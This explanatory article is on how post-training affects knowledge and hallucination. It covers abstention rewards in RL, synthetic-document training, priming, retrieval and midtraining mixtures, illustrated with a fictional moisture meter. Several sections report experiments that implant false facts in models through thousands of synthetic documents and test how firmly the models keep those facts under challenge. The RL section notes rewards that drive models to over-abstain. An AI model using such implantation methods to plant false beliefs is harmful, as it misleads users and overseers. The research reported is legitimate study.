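The same arithmetic applies to RL rewards. The kind of RL used for Olmo 3 compares each answer's score with the average in its group. Under a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" and a false answer get the same score. If a group contains only these, the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a correct answer, "I don't know" scores below the average and becomes less probable. Abstention can therefore only decline. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention quickly fell to almost zero with right-or-wrong rewards.

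*TruthRL* instead gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one of each, the average reward is −0.5, so abstaining gets an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong answer gets −0.5. If the group has one abstention and one correct answer worth 1, the average is +0.5 and abstaining gets −0.5. During training, the model abstained more on questions where its other answers were wrong and less on questions where it had found a correct answer.

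Rewarding abstention can still make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-level reward made abstention rise rapidly early in training while accuracy fell. Right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data, but eliminated abstention. The paper found that most of the training signal about abstention came from groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores highest. The model can also get stuck abstaining, because once it abstains in every attempt at a question, all the scores are equal and it can't learn that it could have answered. To avoid these problems, *KARL* adjusts the reward to an estimate of what the model knows, much as the relabelling methods do for SFT.

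The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines how readily the model abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the formula above, a penalty of 100 means the model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without severe losses in performance, especially in larger models. Some SFT on abstaining before RL also helped when applied carefully, which supports Goldberg's suggestion that RL needs such a start.

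A model that abstains when unsure will lose some correct answers, even if it judges its own confidence perfectly. If it abstains on 1,000 questions that it would answer with 10% confidence, it avoids 900 wrong answers and loses 100 correct ones. At 40% confidence, it avoids 600 wrong answers and loses 400 correct ones. RL can reduce unnecessary losses by teaching the model to distinguish 10% confidence from 40%, but the developer still has to decide how much to penalize wrong answers.

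*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a way to keep the uncertain answers. The model gives an answer together with its confidence c, and its reward combines correctness with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of this form is

r = y − (c − y)².

A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by giving its most probable answer. Giving an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of zero, would get a perfect Brier score but no reward for correctness. The model could still offer an answer with a 10% chance of being right, as long as it states that confidence, though most customers asking what a moisture meter weighs would probably prefer "I don't know".

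Most of these experiments use questions with short answers that a program can check. Schulman noted in 2023 that long answers usually mix true and false statements. He also noted that the reward models OpenAI then used predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but not by how much. Such a preference doesn't clearly determine how much to penalize a false detail.

### How good the evidence is for a general habit

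The 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues and a later one by Kaplan and colleagues, which traced the damage to interference, mainly measured the loss of known facts. A model could keep all those facts and still give a made-up weight for the Tarn 4, so these results don't settle whether Schulman's argument about unfamiliar questions is right.

Kang and colleagues tested this more directly, and their controls are strong evidence that unfamiliar training examples determine what a model says when it doesn't know. The evidence that fine-tuning creates the habit of guessing is weaker. All three TriviaQA datasets contained the same unfamiliar questions and differed only in the responses, so comparing them cannot show whether a model trained on correct answers guesses more than one that never saw those questions. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions.

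Base models guess even before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that learning to imitate text leads to guessing, even if the text contains no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training data is a rough lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. SFT may therefore strengthen an existing tendency, or just fail to remove it.

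The biography test by Becker and colleagues suggests that training on unknown claims teaches a general habit of guessing, at least in the one small model they fine-tuned. The models trained on unknown claims declined to answer far less often than the one trained only on known claims. Losing particular facts would make a model's answers worse, but it would not obviously make the model more willing to give them.

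RL may have strengthened or weakened any habit of guessing that fine-tuning taught, depending on how it scored abstentions. A developer should therefore test the finished assistant directly for invented facts and count them separately from lost facts. The Tarn company could ask its model for the weights, prices and release dates of products whose details the company has never published, and count how often the model gives a figure or date.

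## Adding facts after pretraining through documents

If a support model can't give the Tarn 4's weight, "I don't know" is a better answer than an invented figure, but the company would prefer the correct weight. The manual gives it, but continued pretraining on the manual alone works badly because there is so little text. Researchers have had much better results by having a language model rewrite the source in many forms before training.

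### What a model learns from the raw text

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a model can practically memorise documents and still fail to answer most questions about them. They trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, repeating the text until the model could predict it almost perfectly. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 9.5% of questions about these films correctly before this training and 27.6% afterwards. The original model answered 72.2% correctly when it had the right article in its prompt.

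One reason is that documents spread a fact over several sentences. The article on *Oppenheimer* contains the words "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in a sentence that doesn't name the film. To answer who edited *Oppenheimer*, the model must have connected Lame with a title that appears much earlier. It can predict every word of the article without making that connection, as Allen-Zhu and Li's small models did with biographies. Harder training on the articles improved the answers, but it also made the model lose some of its older knowledge.

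Continued pretraining on raw documents can even make a model worse at answering questions about them. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. The model scored 39.5% without any extra training, where guessing would give 25%. Continued pretraining on the raw texts lowered its score, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and mixed in general text. They suspect that heavy training on a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general command of English, and that one version of each fact was too little to learn from.

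### Rewriting a small corpus

Their remedy, EntiGraph, uses a language model (GPT-4 Turbo in this case) to list the people, places, concepts and other entities in an article. The model then takes these entities two or three at a time and writes a new text about how they are related in the article. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so even a short source can produce a lot of varied text. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

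Continued pretraining on this corpus raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, and accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Simply rephrasing the articles helped much less. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite them repeatedly in easy, medium and hard styles, and stopped at 38 million tokens because the results were already well behind EntiGraph's.

It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which training teaches only the relations that a text states outright. Suppose the Tarn 4's manual says on one page that the meter uses a B2 battery, and on another that B2 batteries must not be charged below freezing. A model trained on the manual may learn both statements but not that the Tarn 4 must not be charged below freezing. EntiGraph would sooner or later write a text about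 the Tarn 4 and cold weather that states the connection. After t synthetic texts, the share of relations that the model knows is about

accuracy(t) = p + C (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here p is the share of relations that the source states directly, and C depends on how many others a reader could work out by following a chain of statements. These others differ in how likely they are to appear in each new text. For a fraction μ(k) of them the chance is aₖ, so the chance that one is still missing after t texts is (1 − aₖ)ᵗ. The formula fits the measured curve well. It also implies a ceiling, because rewriting cannot supply a fact that does not follow from the source, such as the Tarn 4's weight if the company's documents leave it out.

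GPT-4 Turbo was a far stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so Llama was partly learning from GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of the articles. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model that writes the training text needs to be strong. They used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions about each, and trained Llama-2-7B-chat, whose knowledge ends in September 2022. For simple paraphrases, it made no significant difference whether GPT-4o or Llama 2 itself wrote them.

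Training on the unmodified articles again brought only a modest gain. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added up to 40 rewritten versions of each article. A mix of four kinds of rewriting (one for small children, one in the style of Wikipedia, one terse and difficult, and one as questions and answers) worked best, and its accuracy came within a few points of that achieved by giving the model the right article. The question-and-answer version contributed most. This result may overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o wrote both these training questions and the test questions, and including the training questions helped less when Llama 2 wrote them.

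So further rephrasing kept helping with news, but it soon helped less in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used a similar number of versions (about 29 per article). The test questions probably explain much of the difference. The news questions are about events that an article reports, while many of Yang and colleagues' questions are about what an author thinks or why a character acts, which requires connecting several passages.

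An experiment in *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), supports this explanation. They used synthetic document training to teach Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, all the documents were paraphrases of one description. Variety helped a lot on questions about the fact's consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, but hardly mattered for direct questions about the fact.

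A false fact usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1–5 million tokens. EntiGraph's corpus comes to about 1.7 million tokens per article. That is a lot of text about a moisture meter, but it is cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a smaller model would have cost $16. In their tests, results improved considerably when a model revised the documents to state the fact clearly and never contradict it. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference.

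### Questions before documents

The usual order is to train on new documents and then on questions and answers. Jiang and colleagues tried the reverse. They tested each model on questions about 256 films and never trained on any questions about those films. For practice material, they used another 1,720 film articles with questions. The table shows how many test questions each model answered correctly.

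| Training | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

Adding a first round of training on the practice questions alone brought the smaller model to 48.1%. The researchers suggest that a model that already knows how people will ask for facts stores them in a form that is easier to retrieve when it reads new documents.

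Practice questions without their articles barely helped the smaller model, so the benefit came mainly from seeing articles together with the questions they answer, and only partly from learning the form of the questions. Mixing everything together also gave more than half of the total improvement, which agrees with the later experiments by Zhang and colleagues on shuffled biographies and questions. Current models have usually seen many documents and related questions before a company gets them, so they may gain less from extra practice than Llama 2 did. As a precaution, it would still take the Tarn company little extra work to train first on the manuals of older meters, together with customers' questions about them, and then on the Tarn 4's documents.

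### The same content as documents and as chats

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh its goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May 2026, compares several sets of synthetic documents, each in a different style, for teaching the constitution's content to models. Some documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, while others described what Claude tends to do or prefers.

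They then converted each set into chat-format data. For every document, Claude wrote a user's question to which a lightly rephrased version of the document was the answer. The researchers trained separate models on the documents and on the chats, and tested what the models knew about the constitution. Every set of documents beat its chat version on factual recall and on a test of hallucination. On open-ended questions about values and beliefs, the documents were only slightly better. (Constitution documents also improved Claude's conduct in tests, which is a separate question from whether it knew the content.)

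Kutasov and colleagues propose that the difference comes from what each format has previously taught the model. During pretraining, a model learns a vast number of facts from documents, so it is used to absorbing information in that form. From chats, it mostly learns how to use what it already knows. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may therefore teach the model that the facts are true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic. The second possibility is Schulman's argument about fine-tuning, applied to the assistant as a character. It would explain why the gap was clearest on recall and hallucination and small on open-ended questions, which are closer to a test of behaviour.

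The researchers present this as a hypothesis and say they do not fully understand why documents work better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a habit of fabricating, because the chats are also unusual in form. A user asks one question and gets an entire blog post, and the model may learn less from such a chat.

Results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that chats are not always worse than documents. They taught false facts through newly written chats rather than chats converted from documents. These worked less well than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's messages, as is usual, but equally well when it covered the user's messages too. They also taught false facts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through chats alone, because they couldn't train these models on documents, and the largest model adopted the facts most strongly. A habit of fabricating can't have been a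 serious obstacle in these experiments, although the tests measured whether a model stated the taught claim, not whether it invented others.

### When question-and-answer data does better

A large study from Google and Berkeley, *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025), seems to directly contradict Anthropic's result. The researchers first ran two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, they fine-tuned copies of the model on chats in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, and it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

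The two experiments differ in much more than whether they teach style or facts, though their results seem to fit the advice to use fine-tuning for style and pretraining for facts. Choosing among ten tones takes very little information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone experiment also trained and tested the model on the same kind of chat, whereas the other trained it on articles and tested it on questions.

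Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these factors separately, training nearly 700 models on invented facts about people, animals, companies and other subjects. They allowed about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format. These were the main results:

- Short questions and answers were the best or nearly the best training format for every test except multi-step reasoning. They even beat Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill a gap in a Wikipedia-style article.
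- Models learned numbers less well than other facts. Their wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors instead of 578.
- Accuracy fell steadily between 20 facts and 4,000, although the amount of training text grew in proportion.
- Models learned facts about a character they were to play about as well as facts about outside subjects.
- Models often failed to use a new fact as a step in reasoning even when they could state it in answer to a direct question.

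From this they conclude that a fact about a real event is not fundamentally harder to fine-tune than a writing style. The evidence supports the slightly narrower claim that it doesn't matter much whom a fact is about, and that much of the gap between 96.3% and 11% comes from the amount, type and format of the information. A model told that a park ranger called Leif knows 750 miles of trails is still learning a fact, even if the model is supposed to be Leif. The study doesn't directly compare a style and an event with everything else held equal.

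#### Which conditions decide

The disagreement with Anthropic is smaller than it appears. In Zhao and colleagues' example of their article format, a user asks about a rare shrub and the assistant replies with two dense paragraphs about it. This resembles the chat version that did worse in Anthropic's comparison. Neither study compared varied documents with short, direct questions and answers on the same facts.

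The amount of text also differs. Ten thousand characters is around 2,500 tokens, and Slocum and colleagues needed at least 400 times as much to implant their false facts. Zhao and colleagues say that their results are about small fine-tuning sets and that they would expect different trends in continued pretraining. A few thousand tokens per fact leave little room for the variety that makes documents effective, whereas a question with a short answer at least links the subject directly to the fact.

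The last condition is what people will ask. If customers will ask "How long does the Tarn 4 run?", the company should include that question in the training data, in several wordings. If the model also has to plan a day of measurements or compare meters, it needs documents in which the battery life affects what people do. Training on direct questions and answers generalised poorly to reasoning tasks, and varied documents helped most on indirect questions like these. The evidence favours using both if the budget allows.

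### Facts that turn up in the wrong place

A model can learn a new fact and then apply it in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and trained a model on one text at a time by adding it to 20–40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. One text described an imaginary world in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model tended to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

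The priming score measures how much more probable the keyword k has become after unrelated openings T on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

S = average over T of P_after(k | T) / P_before(k | T).

If the probability of "vermilion" after such openings rises from 0.01% to 1%, the score is 100. Openings about other themes, such as countries or jobs, showed much less priming.

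The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above it. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures were enough to cause priming, even with 20 batches between them. The researchers could not identify the mechanism. Surprising words might prime more because the model has to change more to memorise them, which fits PaLM 2, where memorisation and priming rose together, but not Gemma or Llama.

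They found two remedies. The first is to rewrite the text so that the surprise comes in steps. For example, a document could say that the Tarn 4's case has a bright warning colour, a red close to orange, known as vermilion, instead of just saying that the case is vermilion. In the 48 worst cases, this cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other models. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the weight updates. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by 96%, and the model still learned the text. A fact like "nine hours" is probably not surprising enough to cause much priming, but it can still displace the Tarn 3's battery life through the interference that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

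Training on thousands of documents about one fact has a similar side effect. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that the ALS drug Relyvrio had passed easily through its approval process. When they asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model brought up Relyvrio unprompted. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced this effect. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag, and leaving the tag out of the loss, reduced it further. The model still learns the fact, but it learns to bring up the subject after the tag, which never appears in normal use. These measures did not remove the effect completely.

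Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents that deny a claim can lead it to accept the claim, an effect known as negation neglect. This may be because a sentence such as "It is a myth that the Tarn 4 is waterproof" still trains the model to produce "waterproof" after "Tarn 4". The company would do better to write that water damages the Tarn 4, and then ask the trained model whether the Tarn 4 can go in the rain.

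### How firmly a model holds a taught fact

A model might repeat a taught fact when asked but not use it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested what they call belief depth, meaning whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. False facts make this a demanding test because they often conflict with the model's existing knowledge. The 24 facts ranged from invented news dated after the model's knowledge cutoff to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

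They compared three ways of giving the model a fact. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The second was mechanistic editing, which directly changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. The third was synthetic document training, with 40,000 documents per fact.

Editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the facts in practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and in rough estimates that depended on them only indirectly. But when the researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles, the prompted model often dropped the fact, while the document-trained model mostly kept it. The same happened in a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions.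 Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the false beliefs.

A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Blatant falsehoods like this one also required more documents, with more variety. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

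The internal evidence is mixed. A simple classifier trained to separate true from false general statements usually classified the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test, the researchers trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, some of which were also implanted. These classifiers identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented news dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five invented events dated before it. A classifier can detect an implanted falsehood even if the model believes it. For example, the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" unusually often, and the classifiers may have picked up on that.

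This is mostly encouraging for a company with true facts to teach. The Tarn 4's battery life is among the easiest facts to implant because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it. Correcting a fact is harder. If a software update extends the Tarn 3's battery life from six hours to seven, the new documents have to overcome whatever the model learned before. The same robustness is a drawback if the company makes a mistake, because a model that has learned a wrong figure from thousands of documents may keep repeating it even when a customer corrects it from the manual.

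### Leaving the fact out of the weights

The company can also keep the Tarn 4's specifications in a database and add the relevant passage to the prompt when a customer asks a question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to retrieval. Other methods rarely work better for direct questions about a small set of documents.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval raised Llama 3 8B's score from 39.5% to 60.4%, while training on the EntiGraph corpus raised it to 56.2%. Training thus achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval, but it required generating and training on 455 million tokens. Doing both gave 62.6%. The search almost always found the right article, so most of the remaining errors came from how the model used the text. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the article in its prompt, which suggests that better reading comprehension would have helped much more than better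 recall. Even with Jiang and colleagues' best training order, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24 points lower than the same model with the right article in its prompt.

In a more recent news experiment by Abonizio and colleagues, a system that retrieved the single best-matching article was almost as accurate as one given the correct article by the researchers. When the system retrieved five shorter excerpts, accuracy dropped markedly, to roughly that of a model trained on simple paraphrases.

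Retrieval also lowered the model's scores on seven sets of unrelated questions more than almost any training method did. However, the system in that test added news text to every prompt, even for questions about everyday physics. A practical system can skip the search or discard poor matches, and newer models may be better than Llama 2 at ignoring irrelevant text. With training, scores on the unrelated questions also tended to fall as the amount of synthetic text grew.

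Retrieval is the better choice for facts that change, such as prices and stock levels. The company can correct a database entry in seconds, while a new round of training takes longer and may damage neighbouring facts. Retrieval also suits exact figures, which models learn poorly from small fine-tuning sets, and facts that customers rarely ask about. Sun and colleagues found that a strange text caused much less priming when it was only in the prompt than when the model was trained on it. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models abandoned facts given in the prompt when put under pressure, but those facts were false, and a model has less reason to abandon what it quotes from a current manual.

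Training is more useful when the model needs a fact that a search is unlikely to find. Suppose a builder asks for help planning two days of measurements in a house without electricity, and never mentions batteries. A keyword search may not return the page that gives the Tarn 4's nine-hour battery life, but a model that has learned about the meter from varied documents could take that limit into account. The company could teach the model what the Tarn 4 is, what it is for and how it differs from the Tarn 3, and leave the price list in the database.

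## Midtraining: what to mix in, how much and when

Midtraining mixes specialised documents with general text, so the developer has to decide what specialised data to add, how large a share to give it and when to start. Model builders mostly settle these questions by trial and error. The few controlled experiments are about skills such as coding and mathematics, so they are a better guide to teaching skills than facts.

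### What went into Olmo 3's midtraining

Ettinger and colleagues drew the 100 billion tokens for midtraining their 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from a pool more than twenty times that size.

| Kind of data | Share of the tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27% |
| Code | 20% |
| Mathematics | 19% |
| Questions and answers | 14% |
| Worked reasoning | 8% |
| Instructions with responses | 6% |
| Academic PDFs | 5% |

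About a third of the total is web pages and PDFs, the same kinds of text as in pretraining but filtered more strictly. Language models wrote or rewrote most of the rest.

The team restarted the learning-rate schedule instead of continuing the one from pretraining. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had fallen to 0.00003 by the end of pretraining. The team raised it about sevenfold, then lowered it linearly to zero over the 100 billion tokens.

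To test a candidate dataset, the team usually trained on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web pages, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. For mathematics, they ran 80 such trials on 25 sources and kept five. They then tested whole mixtures in full-length runs and followed each with a quick round of SFT to check that the gains carried over.

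In these runs, a model trained on a mixture without mathematics, code or worked reasoning scored 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, and was no better at answering general questions. A mixture without question-answer and instruction data raised the mathematics score to 60.8 but lowered the question-answering score from 73.1 to 65.9.

Instruction data and worked reasoning, which a developer might save for post-training, improved scores on every group of benchmarks even before post-training began. But when the midtraining data contained the special tokens that assistants use to mark where each turn of a chat begins and ends, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 49.4 to 0. The model was putting the tokens into its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read. With ordinary text in place of the tokens, the score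 was 46.0. The team used plain line breaks instead and left the special tokens for SFT.

Midtraining helped much less with knowledge than with mathematics. The MMLU score rose from 62.3 to 66.9, while the mathematics score more than doubled. Some of the MMLU gain may come from practice with exam questions, since the mixture contained 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts. On *Jeopardy!* trivia, the finished base model scored 60.4, about ten points below its predecessor, OLMo 2. The team attributes a slight loss of general knowledge to the emphasis on science and mathematics in both pretraining and midtraining.

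The mathematics gain is also narrower than it looks. One of the datasets contains about 100 new variants of each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, so the model practised on problems very similar to the test problems. Its mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 in the next stage, which taught it to handle long inputs, even though two thirds of that stage's data came from the midtraining mixture.

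### Comparing mixtures one at a time

The Olmo team was building a model, so they changed many things at once. Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on 128 billion tokens, starting with only web text. Partway through, the researchers replaced some of the web text with one of five kinds of specialised data, while a control model continued on web text alone. They then fine-tuned every model on four datasets: Python code, GSM8K, the 1,000 LIMA examples and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

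The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out examples from each dataset, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Data mixed into the web text | Python | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| 5% instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
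| 20% general knowledge and questions | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
| 20% higher-quality web pages | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

When the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token grows by a factor of

exp(L₁ − L₂).

For code this is exp(0.286), or about 1.33, so the model gave the correct tokens about a third more probability. For mathematics the gain was about 10%. Code also helped a little with mathematics, but the other mismatched pairs had almost no effect.

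The five mixtures were not compared on equal terms, however. To avoid repeating data, the researchers started the code mixture after 12.6 billion tokens, mathematics after about 42 billion and the others after about 84 billion. The model therefore saw roughly 23 billion tokens of code but only about 2 billion of instructions. Adding more instructions, or adding them earlier, might have had more effect.

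The general knowledge mixture lowered the loss on SciQ's science questions by only 0.002, but this doesn't show that midtraining is a poor place for facts. The study measured how well each model predicted new examples of a skill or format. It didn't test whether a model could recall a fact that appeared only in the midtraining data, so it doesn't show whether the Tarn company could use midtraining to teach a model the Tarn 4's battery life. Experiments that add particular facts through documents are much better evidence on that.

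### Why midtraining might reduce forgetting

Liu and colleagues also worked out how midtraining could protect what a model learned in pretraining. Let J_P(θ) be the loss on pretraining text of a model with weights θ, and J_T(θ) its loss on the post-training data. Post-training starts from the weights θ₀ and takes K steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇J_T(θₜ).

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇J_T is the direction in which the new loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. If the old loss has no sharp bends, one step changes it by at most

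−η ∇J_P · ∇J_T + ½ L_P η² ‖∇J_T‖²,

where L_P limits how quickly the gradient of the old loss can change. Large gradients also mean fast progress on the new data, and the model can only improve so far, which limits the total of the squared gradients. Adding up all the steps then gives

forgetting ≤ −η Σₜ ∇J_P(θₜ) · ∇J_T(θₜ) + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*),

where forgetting is the rise in the old loss during post-training, and J_T* is the lowest possible loss on the new data.

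The first term measures conflict between the old and new gradients. It is negative when they point in similar directions, because learning the new data then also helps with the old. If they point in opposite directions, each step undoes some earlier learning. The second term measures how far post-training still has to go. When a developer fine-tunes a model on Python, this term is smaller if the model has already seen plenty of code, because it starts closer to the goal of the fine-tuning.

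The formula gives a limit on forgetting rather than a prediction, so a model with a lower limit can still forget more than one with a higher limit. The researchers do not claim that their assumptions hold throughout the training of a large model. The formula also counts forgetting only from θ₀ onwards, which excludes anything the model lost during midtraining.

The experiments do include that loss, because the researchers measured web-text loss at the very end. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model had a web-text loss of 3.018 if it had seen the mathematics mixture and 3.134 if it had not. The code mixture had brought by far the largest gain in skill, but its benefit for web-text loss nearly vanished at this size. After fine-tuning on Python, the loss was 3.070 with the code mixture and 3.075 without it. In the 410-million-parameter model, it was 4.608 with the code mixture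 and 5.032 without it. It is therefore unclear how much protection midtraining offers in models of commercial size.

### Measuring how close two datasets are

The useful mixtures were those that resembled the fine-tuning data, and the researchers wanted a cheap way to identify them in advance. They counted how often each token occurs in each dataset and combined three measures of similarity:

proximity = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × JS.

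The first is the cosine similarity of the two lists of token frequencies. The Jaccard index is the number of distinct tokens that both datasets contain, divided by the number that appear in either. JS is a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A mixture's proximity advantage is then

proximity(mixture, target) − proximity(web text, target),

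where the mixture includes its share of web text. A positive value means that the mixture is closer to the fine-tuning data than plain web text is.

In the 70-million-parameter models, the correlation between this advantage and the improvement after fine-tuning was 0.87, but it was weaker in larger models. Most pairs of mixture and target showed little advantage and little improvement, so a few well-matched pairs probably account for much of the correlation.

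Counting tokens is a reasonable way to tell whether a dataset contains Python, but it ignores word order and meaning. Two manuals would get almost the same score if one gave the Tarn 4 meter's battery life as nine hours and the other as eight. A company can use the measure to help choose data for teaching a model to write the meter's software, but not to check whether the data contains the right facts.

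### When to start and how much to add

The best share of specialised data depends on when midtraining starts. Liu and colleagues tested this with code on their two smallest models, starting midtraining at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens and using shares from 10% to 80%. An 80% share gave the best coding results when midtraining started early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it started at 105 billion tokens.

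A larger share of code did not make up for a later start. Coding loss was lowest for the model trained with 10% code from 42 billion tokens onward, higher with 20% from 63 billion, and highest with 30% from 84 billion. Training ended at 128 billion tokens, so the two models that started later had higher loss even though they trained on about 13 billion tokens of code each, compared with about 9 billion for the first.

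The researchers suggest that models have a "plasticity window", after which they adapt less easily to new kinds of text. Their equations include this loss of plasticity as an assumption, so they don't explain its cause. An obvious possible cause is the learning rate, which had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, so data introduced then could change the weights only slightly. That would explain why late data helps less, but it less easily explains why a large share of data introduced late did worse than a small one.

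Midtraining can work very well even when it starts late. Olmo 3 began midtraining after about 98% of its training tokens, with a mixture that was two-thirds specialised text, and its mathematics score still more than doubled. Raising the learning rate again may have given the late data more influence. Olmo 3 was also far larger, and saw far more specialised text, than the models in the experiment, which had at most 160 million parameters. That experiment isn't enough reason for a developer to reject late midtraining.

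### Midtraining compared with continued pretraining

Liu and colleagues conclude that midtraining is better than continued pretraining, which switches completely to the specialised data. The table shows their results for the 160-million-parameter model. "Web text" is the loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning.

| Training before fine-tuning | Python | Web text after Python | GSM8K | Web text after GSM8K |
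|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Midtraining | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

Midtraining did better than continued pretraining on every measure, but it also started much earlier. For code, the 20% mixture began at 12.6 billion tokens and the full switch at 83 billion. For mathematics, the starting points were about 42 and 105 billion. A timing experiment in the same study showed that code is less useful when introduced late, so continued pretraining may have done worse because it started late, because it lacked general text, or both.

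The timing experiment is better evidence for keeping general text in the mix. Among the models that switched to a code mix at 105 billion tokens, those with 10% code and more web text did better than those with 80% code, even on code. This comparison is more relevant to a company that adapts someone else's finished base model, since the company can't introduce the mix earlier. But it covers only one subject and two very small models.

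### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Midtraining can also determine how much a model gains from RL, which teaches it nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct one is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

This is 1.6% when p is one in a thousand and 56% when p is one in twenty. Midtraining on similar problems can raise p before RL begins.

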